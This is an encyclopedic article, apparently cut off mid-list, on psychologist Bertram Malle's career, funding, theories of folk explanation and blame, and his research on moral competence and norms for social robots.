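# Bertram Malle's work on social cognition, blame and moral competence in robots

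## Career from Graz to Brown and the turn to robots

Bertram F. Malle is an Austrian-born psychologist at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island. He studies how ordinary people decide whether someone acted on purpose, how they explain the act, and how much they blame the person if the act broke a norm. Psychologists know him mostly for a theory of folk explanation, which is how ordinary people, rather than scientists, explain why someone did something, and for a theory of blame that he published with Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe in 2014. Since about 2013 he has also worked in human-robot interaction (HRI), the study of how people and robots perceive, treat and work with each other. There he asks what a robot would need to follow human norms, and whether people blame a machine the way they blame a person.

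### Graz, Stanford and Oregon

Malle was born in Graz, according to Robohub's *Bertram Malle*, and took two master's degrees at the university there. Brown University dates the first, in philosophy and linguistics, to 1987 and the second, in psychology, to 1989. The early papers on the publication list hosted by Brown show little sign of his later work. Several concern EEG mapping of patients with schizophrenia or depression, and others deal with how quickly people answer personality questionnaires. A 1988 conference chapter with G. Schulter is titled "Computers as scientific co-workers", but it would be a stretch to treat it as a forerunner of his robot research.

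He moved to the United States in 1990 and received his PhD from Stanford in 1995. The Society of Experimental Social Psychology gave him its Outstanding Dissertation Award the same year.

At Stanford he also co-wrote a paper well outside his main line of work. In 1994 Felicia Pratto, Jim Sidanius, Lisa Stallworth and Malle introduced social dominance orientation as a measurable personality trait, the degree to which a person wants some social groups to stand above others. In their questionnaire studies, people who scored high on the trait tended to favor ideologies and policies that keep groups unequal. The Society of Experimental Social Psychology gave the article its Scientific Impact Award in 2019. Apart from reprints, Malle has hardly published on the subject since.

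His next post was at the University of Oregon, but biographies disagree about when it began. An older one, *Bertram Malle*, gives 1994, while World Science Festival's *Bertram F. Malle* and the Humanity Centered Robotics Initiative's *HCRI Staff* give 1995. These short biographies share much of their wording, so the number that agree on a year is weak evidence. 1995 is the better choice because Brown University dates the courses he taught at Oregon from that year. Oregon may have appointed him in 1994, before he had finished the degree, but that is a guess.

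Malle rose from assistant to full professor at Oregon and directed its Institute of Cognitive and Decision Sciences from 2001 to 2007. The National Science Foundation (NSF) gave him a CAREER award, its grant for promising junior faculty, which provided $253,312 from 1997 to 2001 for a project on "the folk theory of behavior". In these years he developed his account of how people explain behavior. One of his first coauthors on the topic was Joshua Knobe, later a well-known experimental philosopher at Yale, who wrote "The folk concept of intentionality" (1997) with him.

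Malle moved to Brown in September 2008 and served as president of the Society of Philosophy and Psychology in 2009–2010. His grants from this period shifted from explanation toward morality. The NSF paid $264,605 for research on whether people's inferences about one another's intentionality, mind and morality form a hierarchy, and the John Templeton Foundation paid $274,029 for a study of what ordinary people mean by free will and how that bears on their moral judgments. In January 2013 the Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy, began a four-year grant of $713,571 on the role of emotion in moral judgment. The Navy first paid for his work on robots a year later.

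### The robotics initiative at Brown

The computer scientist Michael Littman returned to Brown as a full professor in the summer of 2012. He specializes in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. About a year later, a group of Brown faculty started the Humanity Centered Robotics Initiative, led by Littman and Malle. In Brown University's *Robotics initiative gets University support*, Malle explained why a psychologist would be interested. Robots were leaving the factory floor and entering society as "partners, team members, and caretakers", he said, so someone had to find out how people perceive and deal with them.

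Brown's provost backed the Humanity Centered Robotics Initiative with $1,020,000 for 2015 to 2020, intended for an associate director, a postdoctoral researcher, symposia, and seed grants to new projects. The initiative said it aimed to find needs in society that robots could meet and then build robots to meet them, while trying to avoid replacing workers or limiting access to the privileged.

Malle and Littman also ran a research project with the Brown cognitive scientist Joseph Austerweil, funded with $413,092 from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's long-range research agency. They wanted to model how people hold social and moral norms in mind, in a form that engineers could later build into robots. A norm here is an instruction to act or not act in a given context, one that enough members of a community follow and expect others to follow. A related program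 from the initiative entered the IBM Watson AI XPRIZE, a $5 million competition, and the judges placed it among the top ten of 59 teams.

### The naval project

The largest step into robotics came in 2014. Tucker (2014) reported in *Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals* that the Office of Naval Research had committed $7.5 million over five years to a group of universities to study how to give autonomous robots a sense of right and wrong. Brown's share was $1,377,030, a little under a fifth, and ran from January 2014 to December 2019.

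Paul Bello, who directed the cognitive science program at the naval office, gave Tucker the Navy's reasons. Automation was advancing quickly, self-driving cars were already legal in several states, and researchers were "playing catch-up" on the ethics. Bello pointed out that even an unarmed robot may face a moral choice, such as whom to evacuate first after a disaster. He was thinking mainly of rescue and medical uses but would not rule out robots in a theater of war.

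The project's title was "Moral competence in computational architectures for robots". Moral competence is the set of capacities that people expect of a moral agent: knowing norms, judging, deciding, acting and communicating. Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist who directs the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts, was the principal investigator. His group planned to build everything on DIARC, a software architecture that combines a robot's perception, language and reasoning in one system.

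Selmer Bringsjord of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute contributed formal logic, working with Naveen Govindarajulu and Mei Si. The institute's *Rensselaer Professors Part of Team Funded To Teach Robots Right From Wrong* (2014) describes his design. Every decision the robot makes first goes through a very fast ethical check in simple logic. If the check finds a problem, the robot starts slower reasoning in logics that Bringsjord's group invented for the task. Bringsjord thought the second stage was unavoidable because no finite set of rules written in advance can cover every situation in a war.

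His example was a robot medic that is taking urgently needed medication to a field hospital when it comes across a Marine with a broken thigh bone. The robot must decide whether to stop. If it does, it finds that the Marine may bleed to death unless it applies traction, and it must then decide whether it may cause the intense pain that traction will bring. Bringsjord's group, the RAIR Lab, also used a simpler case with two injured soldiers and one health pack, in which the robot must help at least one soldier rather than freeze.

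Malle was responsible for the human side of the project. In a May 2014 interview with Kevin Stacey for Brown's news service, he described three stages. His lab would first study how moral competence works in people, including the words they use for moral criticism and how they learn norms. It would then work with the computer scientists to turn those mechanisms into software, with the theory of blame among the first candidates. Once a prototype existed, the lab would show it to people and ask whether they trusted its judgments, found its explanations convincing, and would leave a loved one in its care.

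Malle would not promise Stacey an algorithm for moral reasoning. He argued that human moral competence is not a single module in the brain, and that engineers should not hope to build it as one in a robot. He was much less cautious about whether they should try. "Keeping robots amoral would simply be unethical," he argued, because a robot that cares for someone's ailing mother will face moral decisions whatever its designers intend.

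The team also had two consultants, Knobe and the Georgetown legal scholar John Mikhail. Bello, the Navy's program officer, later wrote with Malle and Scheutz on norms in artificial agents in 2019 and with Malle on computational approaches to morality in 2023. The collaboration between Malle and Scheutz has lasted longest. They first published together in 2014, with two conference papers, won a best paper award at the main HRI conference in 2015 for an experiment on how people judge a robot in a moral dilemma, and were still publishing articles together in 2025.

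The project had critics from the start. The roboticist Noel Sharkey told Tucker that it would not produce a moral robot, because a moral agent has to understand others and know what it is to suffer. A robot with ethical rules installed "won't really care", he said, and will only follow its designer's idea of ethics. But Scheutz had defined moral competence as the ability to learn, reason with, act on and talk about the conventions people tend to agree on, and a machine might do all of that without caring about anything. Sharkey's objection therefore applies more to the phrase "moral robot", which the press and sometimes Malle used, than to the project.

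Sharkey also worried about how robots would be used. He found it acceptable to program a robot to schedule help for wounded soldiers, but "deeply troubling" to extend such a system to weapons that decide for themselves whom to kill. No definition of competence resolves that concern. Malle and Scheutz later studied public opinion on the subject. In 2019 they published an experiment on a lethal strike dilemma, with Stuti Thapa Magar, and in 2021 a chapter on how people see robots with the capacity to kill.

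### A robotic cat that finds the keys

The initiative's best-known civilian project aimed to make Hasbro's Joy for All Companion Pets smarter. The toy maker was already selling these animatronic cats and dogs to keep older people company. In 2017 the NSF granted the project about $1 million over three years, with Malle as principal investigator and Littman as co-principal investigator. The team called the project ARIES, for Affordable Robotic Intelligence for Elderly Support.

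The Humanity Centered Robotics Initiative announced the partnership with Hasbro on its news page. The improved pet would help its owner find lost objects such as keys or eyeglasses and remember to take medication, which matters most to people with mild dementia. Malle wanted it to guide people with "gestures, nudges, purrs" rather than speech. Littman stressed that the existing pets cost about $100, while comparable robots cost $5,000 to $6,000. The team planned to spend the first year asking older adults what they needed, and hoped to test a prototype with them by the end of the third. Clinicians from Providence hospitals took part, as did Claudia Rébola, an industrial designer at the University of Cincinnati. Work on the idea continued after the grant ended. "What does a meow mean?", a paper by Vivienne Chi, Rébola and Malle that was in press in 2026, deals with how a companion robot can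 make itself understood without speech.

### Who paid

Brown University publishes the sums for all of Malle's grants. These are the larger ones since 2013, together with a small Army subaward:

| Funder | Purpose | Sum | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Naval Research | Emotion in moral judgment | $713,571 | 2013–2017 |
| Office of Naval Research | Moral competence in robots (Brown's share) | $1,377,030 | 2014–2019 |
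| Brown University, provost | Humanity Centered Robotics Initiative | $1,020,000 | 2015–2020 |
| DARPA | Norms in humans and machines | $413,092 | 2016–2017 |
| National Science Foundation | Companion robot for older adults | $999,803 | 2017–2020 |
| Army Research Laboratory | Trust between soldiers and robots | $50,000 | 2017–2018 |
| Air Force Office of Scientific Research | Moral justification and trust in machines | $997,000 | 2021–2024 |
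| Deloitte | Framework for assessing trust | $203,376 | 2022–2024 |
| Defense Department, AI office | Validating a measure of trust in artificial agents | $215,763 | 2024–2025 |

Defense agencies account for roughly $3.8 million of the $6 million in the table. The split is approximate because Malle shared some of these grants with other investigators and not every entry lists Brown's portion separately. The grants from early in the decade are about moral judgment and norms, and nearly all the later ones are about trust.

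### Books

Malle has written or edited these main books:

- *Intentions and Intentionality* (2001), edited with Louis Moses and Dare Baldwin, is a collection on how people recognize intentional action and why the distinction matters so much in social life.
- *The Evolution of Language out of Pre-Language* (2002), edited with the linguist Talmy Givón, includes Malle's chapter on how language and the ability to infer other people's mental states may have developed together.
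- *How the Mind Explains Behavior* (2004) is his own monograph and the fullest statement of the theory of folk explanation.
- *Other Minds* (2005), edited with Sara Hodges, is about how people bridge the gap between their own mind and someone else's.
- *The Cambridge Handbook of Moral Psychology* (2025), edited with the philosopher Philip Robbins, is a 664-page survey that tries to bring philosophers and experimental psychologists closer together. Malle wrote its chapter on blame and punishment.
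- Malle's *Concise Introduction to Moral Psychology* (2026) treats morality as a union of a group's norms and the capacities of its individual members. A bookseller announced the 240-page volume for about 28 October 2026. Malle's own list still had it in press that June, and its appearance remains unconfirmed.

### Present posts

Malle is still a professor at Brown, where his department, now called Cognitive and Psychological Sciences, has dropped "Linguistic" from its name. He teaches social psychology, moral psychology, statistics and a course on blame and punishment. He also heads the Social Cognitive Science Research Lab, which offers other researchers its trust questionnaire and a database of robots' appearance. He is a fellow of four learned societies, most recently the Cognitive Science Society, which elected him in 2024. In the winter semester of 2024/25 he was a visiting fellow at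 the Center for Advanced Studies of LMU Munich. The researcher Mathias Twardawski had invited him, according to LMU's *Prof. Bertram F. Malle, PhD*.

Malle's connections to Colby College and the Humanity Centered Robotics Initiative are less certain. *Bertram F. Malle*, a profile on the website of Colby's Davis Institute for AI, displays a date in May 2026 but lists no role for him at the college. Its biography credits him with 130 articles, but LMU counted more than 170 in 2024, so the text is probably several years old. The initiative's undated staff page still lists him as co-director, alongside postdoctoral researchers who held those posts around 2017. The provost's grant ended in 2020, and Brown's current profile of Malle mentions the co-directorship only in the entry for that grant. He co-led the initiative, but these sources don't establish that he still does.

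## How people explain behavior and assign blame

When Malle began studying folk explanation in the 1990s, psychologists already had a standard account of it, attribution theory, which goes back to Fritz Heider's work in the 1950s. In this account, ordinary people are amateur scientists looking for the causes of behavior. Some of those causes lie in the person, like traits and moods, and the rest lie in the situation. Simply Psychology's *Attribution Theory* credits Heider with this dichotomy and presents it as the foundation of the field. Malle thinks most psychologists misread Heider. In a 2008 article on Heider's legacy, he argued that the distinction Heider cared about was between what people do on purpose and what merely happens.

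Malle's own theory starts from that line. Suppose Tom gets up early and clears the snow from his neighbor's driveway. Asked why, one person answers "because she's just had an operation" and another "because he wanted to help". An attribution researcher would file the operation under the situation and the wish to help under the person, although both answers give something Tom had in mind when he decided to do it. If the first speaker instead said "because he knew she'd just had an operation", the researcher would file the same consideration under the person, even though only the grammar had changed.

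### What counts as doing something on purpose

In a 1997 paper, Malle and Knobe studied what ordinary people mean by "intentional". They had students read short descriptions of 20 behaviors and rate how intentional each one was. Half the students received a definition of the word and half did not. The definition made no difference. Students largely agreed with one another either way, so they evidently already shared a concept of intentionality. Other students explained in their own words what it means to do something intentionally, and their answers mentioned desire, belief, intention and awareness.

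Malle and Knobe found the fifth condition, skill, by writing stories in which people got the result they were trying for and varying whether those people had the ability to bring it about. The Psychologist gives the example of a lottery. A person may want to win, intend to win and even believe they will win, but nobody would say they won intentionally.

Tom meets all five conditions. He wants his neighbor to be able to get out (desire), thinks shoveling will achieve that (belief), has decided to do it (intention), knows what he is doing (awareness), and can shovel well enough that the clear driveway is no accident (skill). People usually recognize an intentional act at a glance, without checking each condition, but when they call it intentional they imply that it meets all five.

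Desire differs from intention in that people can want things they have no control over, such as good weather, but can only intend to do something themselves. Malle and Knobe (2001) studied how people use the two concepts and set aside the philosophical question of what desires and intentions really are. The whole theory is likewise about how people make sense of minds, and it could be right even if minds work quite differently.

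In *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, Chandrashekar, Chan and colleagues (2022) returned to the first of the 1997 studies and compared intentionality ratings from the actor's and observer's perspectives. Ratings were higher, on average, from the actor's perspective. Two people who share a concept of intentionality therefore won't necessarily apply it equally readily to the same act.

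### Four ways of explaining

Once people have settled whether a behavior was intentional, they look for different kinds of explanation. Malle distinguishes four, which he calls modes.

| Mode | What it explains | An explanation of Tom's morning |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Unintended behavior | "He slipped because the steps were icy." |
| Reason | Why someone chose to act | "He thought she couldn't get her car out." |
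| Causal history of reasons | Where the person's reasons came from | "He grew up in a village where everyone did that." |
| Enabling factor | How the person managed to do it | "He'd borrowed a snow blower." |

A reason explanation cites the beliefs and desires in light of which the agent chose to act. Suppose Tom clears his neighbor's driveway before work. Life in a village may well have made him the kind of man who thinks of his neighbor when it snows, but he need not have thought about the village that morning, so it belongs to the causal history of his reasons. Traits belong there too. "He's a kind man" gives the background to Tom's reasons without saying what they were, so the personality explanations at the center of attribution theory are one variety of causal history explanation. Tom's snow blower is an enabling factor, which explains how he got the driveway cleared before work but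 not why he wanted to clear it.

The modes also gave Malle a new way to examine one of the best-known claims in social psychology, Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett's 1971 proposal that people explain their own behavior by the situation and other people's by their character. In a 2006 meta-analysis of 173 published studies, he found an average difference of between −0.016 and 0.095 standard deviations, depending on how he computed it. Psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small. After corrections for possible publication bias, the average difference was zero.

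The average conceals that the predicted difference appeared for negative events but reversed for positive ones. That pattern looks much more like the self-serving bias, the tendency to take credit for success and blame circumstances for failure. Simply Psychology, citing a 2020 meta-analysis of 69 studies, describes this bias as moderate and conditional. For decades, psychologists had cited a handful of studies that supported the predicted difference, while many null or contrary results never appeared in reviews and textbooks.

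In studies reported in 2007, Malle, Knobe and Sarah Nelson coded explanations by mode and found three differences between how people explain their own actions and how observers explain them. People explaining their own actions gave relatively more reasons and fewer causal histories than observers did. Among their reasons, they cited more beliefs and fewer desires. They were also more likely to state a belief as a plain fact. Explaining why he helped a woman, Tom would say "She couldn't get her car out." A man across the street is likelier to say "He's always been like that" or "He wanted her to like him", and if he mentions Tom's belief at all, he may add "he thought". Unlike Tom, he has to guess what Tom was considering, and a general motive is easier to guess than a specific belief about a car.

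### The path to blame

Intentionality has the same sorting role in the theory of blame. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe call their account the path model in *A Theory of Blame* (2014). In an earlier chapter (2012), they called it a step model because each judgment builds on the one before.

In this theory, blame is a graded moral judgment of an agent for violating a norm, and it takes into account cause, intention, reasons and preventability. It differs from anger, since people can be angry at the weather. It also differs from judging an act wrong, because people who blame owe others a justification, which the theory calls warrant. Someone may say "It's just wrong, I can't tell you why", but "He deserves blame, but I can't tell you why" would be socially unacceptable. Malle and colleagues avoid the word "responsibility", which they consider "hopelessly equivocal" because researchers have used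 it for causality, obligation, intentionality and sometimes blame.

Suppose Tom's neighbor finds a long scratch on her car door. She has noticed something bad, a step that Guglielmo describes as typically intuitive in his review *Moral judgment as information processing* (2015). Next she wants to know whether anyone caused it. If a branch fell on the car, she may be upset, but there is nobody to blame. If Tom scratched it with his shovel, she will want to know whether he meant to, and what she considers next will depend on the answer.

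If Tom scratched the door on purpose, she considers his reasons. She would blame him most if he did it in revenge for her parking in his space. If he damaged the paint while forcing the door open to free a child from a freezing car, she would blame him very little, though he acted just as intentionally.

If the shovel slipped, she has no reasons to weigh, because he had none for scratching the car. She first considers whether he should have prevented the damage. He should have, because anyone who shovels snow beside someone else's car has an obligation to be careful. Then she considers whether he could have prevented it, which includes being able to foresee the harm as well as being physically able to stop it. He could have if the car was in plain view and he had room to work around it. But if a drift had buried the car and he had no way of knowing it was there, she has little reason to blame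 him. Malle and colleagues concede that there is little direct evidence on obligation, because most experimenters write stories in which the agent obviously had one.

In the model, people need not work through every step each time. Someone who hears that a man forgot his wife's birthday knows at once that he didn't mean to and that he was supposed to remember. In a school shooting, cause and intention are already clear. The order of the steps matters mainly when people lack information.

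### The side-effect objection

Knobe, Malle's coauthor in 1997, found a case that seemed to contradict part of their joint work. In his 2003 story, the head of a company starts a program to raise profits. He knows it will harm the environment and says he doesn't care. About 80% of participants said he harmed the environment intentionally. In another version, the program will help the environment and he cares just as little, but most participants said he did not help it intentionally.

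The chairman in Knobe's experiment wants neither side effect, so people seem not to require desire in order to call an action intentional when the outcome is bad. Knobe inferred that an early moral judgment shapes how people see causes and minds. He thinks moral considerations are part of how people apply these concepts, rather than a bias. If he is right, the path model has the order wrong at its most important point, because people would already be judging morally before they decide whether the act was intentional.

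Guglielmo and Malle responded in two 2010 papers. In one, participants chose the most accurate description of the executive's behavior. Only 1% chose "intentionally", and 86% chose "knowingly". Guglielmo and Malle argued that the original participants had called the behavior intentional because a yes-or-no question gave them no other way to say that he had knowingly done something bad. The other paper examined why people tend to call a lucky shot intentional if it kills someone but not if it hits a bullseye. Participants saw the bullseye as harder to hit. When Guglielmo and Malle held difficulty constant, participants took skill into account for good and bad acts alike.

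The drop from 80% to 1% makes it hard to believe that the participants thought the executive wanted the harm. It doesn't explain why people answer the same crude question differently for harm and for help. The survey article *The Knobe Effect* divides the proposed explanations into those that appeal to the concept of intentional action and those that do not. Guglielmo and Malle's explanation is in the second group because it appeals to the wording of the question.

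Lawrence Ngo and colleagues, in *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* (2015), make a purely verbal explanation harder to accept. They used 40 pairs of stories and an eight-point scale instead of a yes-or-no question, and participants still rated acts with bad consequences as more intentional in three versions of the experiment. For the bad outcomes, the strength of their emotional reaction predicted their ratings. The scale still offered no way to answer "knowingly", so Guglielmo and Malle can keep their explanation, but it does not account for the link with emotion. In-Mind's *CEO's, morality, and minds* suggests a compromise in which people set different thresholds of intentionality for good and bad behavior, which may be useful.

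### Testing the order

Guglielmo and Malle, in *Information-Acquisition Processes in Moral Judgments of Blame* (2017), tested the path more directly. They gave participants bare reports of bad events to see what they wanted to know next. In one study participants accepted or declined offered pieces of information, and in another they could ask whatever they liked. People tended to look for causes first, then for intention, and then for reasons if the act was intentional or preventability if it wasn't. They kept to this order under time pressure (two seconds per offer, according to an early account of the work). The results were messier for accidents than for intentional acts, because people also asked about background details and who else might have been involved.

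In "Two paths to blame" (2017), Monroe and Malle tested whether people judge blame for intentional and unintentional acts along separate paths. Participants read a sentence such as "Eric broke Monica's arm", which most people take to describe an accident, and judged how much blame Eric deserved. They then learned either whether he could have prevented it, which fits an accident, or his reason for breaking her arm, which implies that he meant to do it. In three studies, people took longer to revise their judgment when the new information made them switch paths. Early versions of the experiment found this delay among both students and members of the community. The delay persisted when switches were much more common than non-switches, so surprise alone can't explain it.

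These experiments are good evidence that intentionality changes which facts people consider. They are weaker evidence about the order in which people consider those facts when they have them all at once, and Malle and colleagues do not insist on a fixed order in that case.

### Blame first, evidence later

Mark Alicke, a psychologist at Ohio University, regards biases as "central rather than peripheral to the psychology of blame" (Alicke, 2000). In his culpable control model, people react immediately to the agent, the act and the harm. This reaction makes them want to blame someone, and they then interpret the evidence about cause and intention to support that blame.

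His best-known evidence is a vignette experiment in which different groups read different versions of a short story about a driver who speeds home and causes an accident. Participants considered the driver more of a cause of the accident if he was hurrying to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide a present for his parents.

Malle and colleagues reply that a man with cocaine to hide may also drive faster and pay less attention. Alicke did not measure whether participants assumed this, so the experiment cannot separate prejudice from a reasonable guess. Malle and colleagues make a similar argument about the claim that severe outcomes inflate blame. A 2000 meta-analysis by Jennifer Robbennolt found an average correlation of only .17 between severity and blame. In one set of studies, a homeowner shoots a man who turns out to be either a burglar or his daughter's boyfriend. People blame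 the homeowner more if the victim was the boyfriend. But compared with a group that never learned who the victim was, learning that he was the boyfriend typically did not raise blame significantly, while learning that he was a burglar lowered it. A desire to blame should have raised blame in the boyfriend case and not lowered it in the burglar case.

These objections are reasonable, but they make the path model hard to test. If almost any fact about a person's character can count as a clue to what they were thinking, hardly any experiment with an unpleasant character could count against the model. Malle and colleagues write that their opponents' studies of this kind face "a nearly insurmountable challenge", but the same difficulty protects their own theory from refutation. They do propose a way to tell bias from sensible inference. A desire to blame should distort every judgment at once,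 from cause to intention to reasons, whereas a sensible inference should change only the judgment the clue bears on.

*Psychological Inquiry* published the theory in 2014 with commentaries and a reply by Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, "Paths to blame and paths to convergence". Six experiments that Monroe and Malle published in 2019 gave a stronger answer to Alicke. Participants judged an offense, learned something new about it and could then revise their judgment. People who want to blame should readily accept aggravating facts and resist mitigating ones. But in the first four experiments, with students, internet users and members of the community, participants adjusted their blame about equally in both directions. They also did not stay anchored to their first judgment. In an earlier report of the work, revised judgments reached the same average level as those of people who had received all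 the facts at once.

The fifth experiment gave participants a second mental task to do at the same time, and the symmetry remained. In the sixth, it broke down when people judged members of an outgroup. Monroe and Malle attribute this to weaker social pressure to justify blame in such cases. This is a considerable limitation, because much of the blame that matters in politics and in court is directed at members of other groups.

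Other commentators' objections were less about bias than about the image of blame as a path. In *The Prototype Model of Blame* (2014), Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argued that people compare an event with a typical case of wrongdoing, in which an intentional agent harms a suffering victim. In *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, Spellman described a process that repeats and runs in both directions as people imagine how things might have gone otherwise. *A Theory of Blame* already allows for shortcuts and for "iterative cycles" of judgment and emotion, so the theories differ less than their names suggest. A prototype theory would still have to explain why people who lack information ask for it in such a regular order.

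In *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, Niemi and Young (2014) presented a harder case as a possible exception to standard models of blame. The path model can describe part of how people blame rape victims. People who dwell on what a victim might have done differently come to see the assault as preventable, and they blame the victim more. But the process is supposed to begin with someone who broke a norm, and the victim broke none. The model doesn't explain why people apply this reasoning to the victim at all.

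### Blame between people

Malle's later work on blame gives more weight to the blamer's community. He and three colleagues argue in *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* (2022) that moral criticism can correct a transgressor's behavior but burdens the critic, the transgressor and the community, so communities set standards of evidence for it. People asked to justify their blame can point to cause, intention, reasons and preventability, and expecting to be asked pressures them to consider the evidence in the first place. This also helps explain the outgroup result from 2019, because people may not expect their own group to demand much evidence against an outsider.

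In 2025, Malle published his handbook chapter on blame and punishment and another that Brown University lists as "Blaming badly, blaming well". Judging by their titles, the two chapters go beyond how people arrive at blame to consider how well they do it and how it relates to punishment.

The social account also suggests a limit on whom people can easily blame. In an interview published as *Blame Series Bonus*, Andrew Aghapour wanted to know why people find it so hard to blame institutions. Malle agreed with him that the psychological mechanisms of blame are tuned to individual human beings, because people can learn to use them only with individuals.

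## What a morally competent and trustworthy robot would need

People expect certain moral capacities of one another, and Malle thinks they will expect at least some of them of any robot they live or work with. His proposal for designing such robots therefore begins with humans. Malle and Scheutz (2014), in *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, divided human moral competence into four components:

- a system of norms, with the language and concepts to communicate about them
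- moral cognition and affect, which means noticing and judging violations
- moral decision making and action
- moral communication, such as criticizing, explaining and apologizing

Later versions divide the list differently but hardly change its content. Malle (2015), in *Integrating robot ethics and machine morality*, counts five elements because he separates the vocabulary from the norms. Malle and Scheutz, in *Learning How to Behave* (2019), call norms and vocabulary the two constituents of moral competence and treat the rest as activities. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, return to four by combining norms and vocabulary in a "moral core".

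Malle and Scheutz set aside whether a robot could be a full moral agent, a question that soon leads to disputes about consciousness and free will. A robot can have some components of moral competence and lack others, or have one only to a degree, as children do. A security robot might recognize violations well without being fit to make its own moral decisions.

### A robot nurse and a dose of morphine

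Malle returned several times to the case of a cancer patient who begs a robot nurse for more morphine when the doctor who must approve it can't be reached.

The robot needs to know the norms that apply. Nurses, for example, are expected not to raise a dose without approval and not to leave patients in agony. Malle and Scheutz proposed in 2015 that people hold norms in a flexible hierarchy, with concrete rules at the bottom, principles like being polite to the elderly in the middle, and values like respect at the top. Each context activates some of these norms and slightly changes their order of importance.

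The robot also needs words for norms, for violations and for responses to violations, if only to notice when the patient is making a moral complaint. Malle suggested starting with a small set of typical words. To find such words for moral criticism, his lab asked 300 people to rate 28 verbs, each person on one of 12 properties, such as how strong the critic's emotion was. The ratings reduced to two dimensions, the intensity of the criticism and whether the critic directs it at the offender. A robot could begin with a few verbs from each corner of that space.

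For moral judgment, Malle and Scheutz draw on the theory of blame. They give the example "Sharon took a t-shirt out of the store without paying", which about 75% of people judge intentional. If the robot then learns that she was homeless and needed a shirt, it should become surer that she meant to take it. If it learns instead that she forgot to take the shirt off in the fitting room, it should conclude that she didn't mean to. The robot nurse would need the same ability to judge a colleague who had left the patient in pain, because it matters whether the colleague knew.

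Malle found little evidence that moral judgment requires emotion, so he thinks a robot without feelings could judge competently. It might still have to sound concerned, because a robot that calmly announces that a man deserves "a significant amount of blame" for hitting a child could upset the people around it.

The decision about the morphine is hard because either choice violates a norm. Malle argues that the robot wouldn't need free will in any metaphysical sense, since most people take free will to mean little more than the ability to choose and act without much constraint. It also wouldn't need empathy to restrain its selfishness, because engineers need not give it selfish desires. But empathy also leads others to trust a person, and a robot would have to earn that trust by showing that it cares. Malle judges caring by what the robot does, such as attending to the patient, giving her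 priority and helping her, and he thinks such behavior need not be deceptive. Sharkey's objection that a moral robot "won't really care" is strongest here, because a patient who mistakes the robot's attention for sympathy may feel deceived when she learns that it feels nothing, even if it looked after her well.

The robot has to explain its actions. If it raises the dose on purpose, the doctor will want its reasons. If it gives too much by accident, the doctor will want to know the cause and what the robot could have done to prevent it. Malle thinks robots may have advantages over people in moral communication. They could refuse an unlawful order without fearing rejection, or quietly warn a police officer of an imminent violation without the anger that makes people defensive. Loyalty is a greater obstacle. Soldiers are often reluctant to report violations by members of their own unit, and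 Malle expects them to reject a robot that does. The robot would first have to earn their trust and then announce that it is obliged to report.

### Morality or safety

In the 2014 interviews, including Stacey's *Right from Wrong* (2014), Malle also used the morphine case to argue that engineers should build such robots, because keeping robots amoral would be unethical. Another of his examples was a self-driving car whose drunk owner wants to take the wheel because his child is having a seizure and needs a hospital. He told Stacey that a robot would handle such cases with "a distributed network of processes" connecting perception, norms, learning, decisions and communication.

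van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, examined the usual reasons for giving robots moral reasoning, among them that it is inevitable, that it prevents harm and that the public needs to trust robots. They found these reasons inadequate. van Wynsberghe and Robbins want machine ethicists to supply better ones before anyone develops such robots further for sale. They distinguish moral reasoning from decisions about safety, and the distinction weakens the argument from harm. If the aim is to stop robots from hurting people, engineers can make them safe without making them moral.

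The morphine case is a good reply up to a point. A robot that never exceeds the prescribed dose protects the patient from an overdose but leaves her in pain, and safety alone doesn't determine which matters more. But the hospital could make sure that the robot can always reach a doctor, so Malle's argument is only as strong as the case for letting robots make such decisions alone. In 2015 he based that case on the lack of money and staff in education, medicine and elder care, and on how unpredictable people are, which makes it impossible to program every response in advance. These are good reasons to want adaptable robots, but they don't establish that a robot should decide about opioids by itself. Other philosophers have replied to van Wynsberghe and Robbins that the reasons for responsible development are strong on balance, so the dispute remains open.

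Malle expects people to hold autonomous robots responsible for their mistakes. He regards this as an advantage because blame could correct a robot much faster than a liability suit could. But blame can correct a robot only if it learns from criticism, and blame doesn't help a patient the robot has already harmed.

### What it takes to have a norm

All the components depend on norms. In the abstract of a talk at Graz, Malle called following norms "a much harder problem than it may seem". Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) explained why in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*. They define a norm as something people both do and demand of one another. Standing in line to order coffee is a norm, but putting milk in it is only a common preference because nobody demands that others do it.

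Norms depend heavily on context. When the researchers asked people what one should do in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms people named applied to only one scene. A robot must therefore recognize where it is, what is going on and who is present in what role. Recognizing the context also saves computation. The robot can't check every action against every norm it knows, but it can start with what its context requires and ask for clarification if someone gives it a goal that doesn't fit.

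Norms also vary in strength. English speakers largely agree on how to order phrases such as "frowned upon" and "forbidden", or "suggested" and "required", by strength. Malle and colleagues represent the strength of a norm for action *A* in context *C* with a function D(*A*, *C*). A value of 0 means that the action is prohibited, 0.5 that it is optional, and 1 that it is prescribed. When norms conflict, the robot looks for the course of action whose violations are least serious in total. A violation is more serious if the norm is stronger or the violation lasts longer. For the robot nurse, leaving the patient in pain would become more serious with every hour that the doctor couldn't be reached.

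In one version of this scheme, the share of people who follow a norm determines how certain the robot is about the norm's strength. This is questionable, because Malle and colleagues themselves point out that people sometimes keep strongly demanding a behavior even as fewer of them practice it. A robot should be able to represent a strict rule that many people break without concluding that the rule is unclear.

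### Learning and teaching norms

Malle and colleagues describe four kinds of evidence from which people learn norms, and each has gaps.

- **Instruction** is the most direct, but people rarely state their norms, and a stated norm never fully specifies when it applies.
- **Behavior** shows what people do but reveals little about prohibitions, since there is usually nothing to see when people obey them. It can also mislead. On a hot beach many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line is a norm.
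- **Consequences** help to tell the two apart. Everyone would rather be served at once, so waiting has a cost, and people who accept such a cost are probably following a norm.
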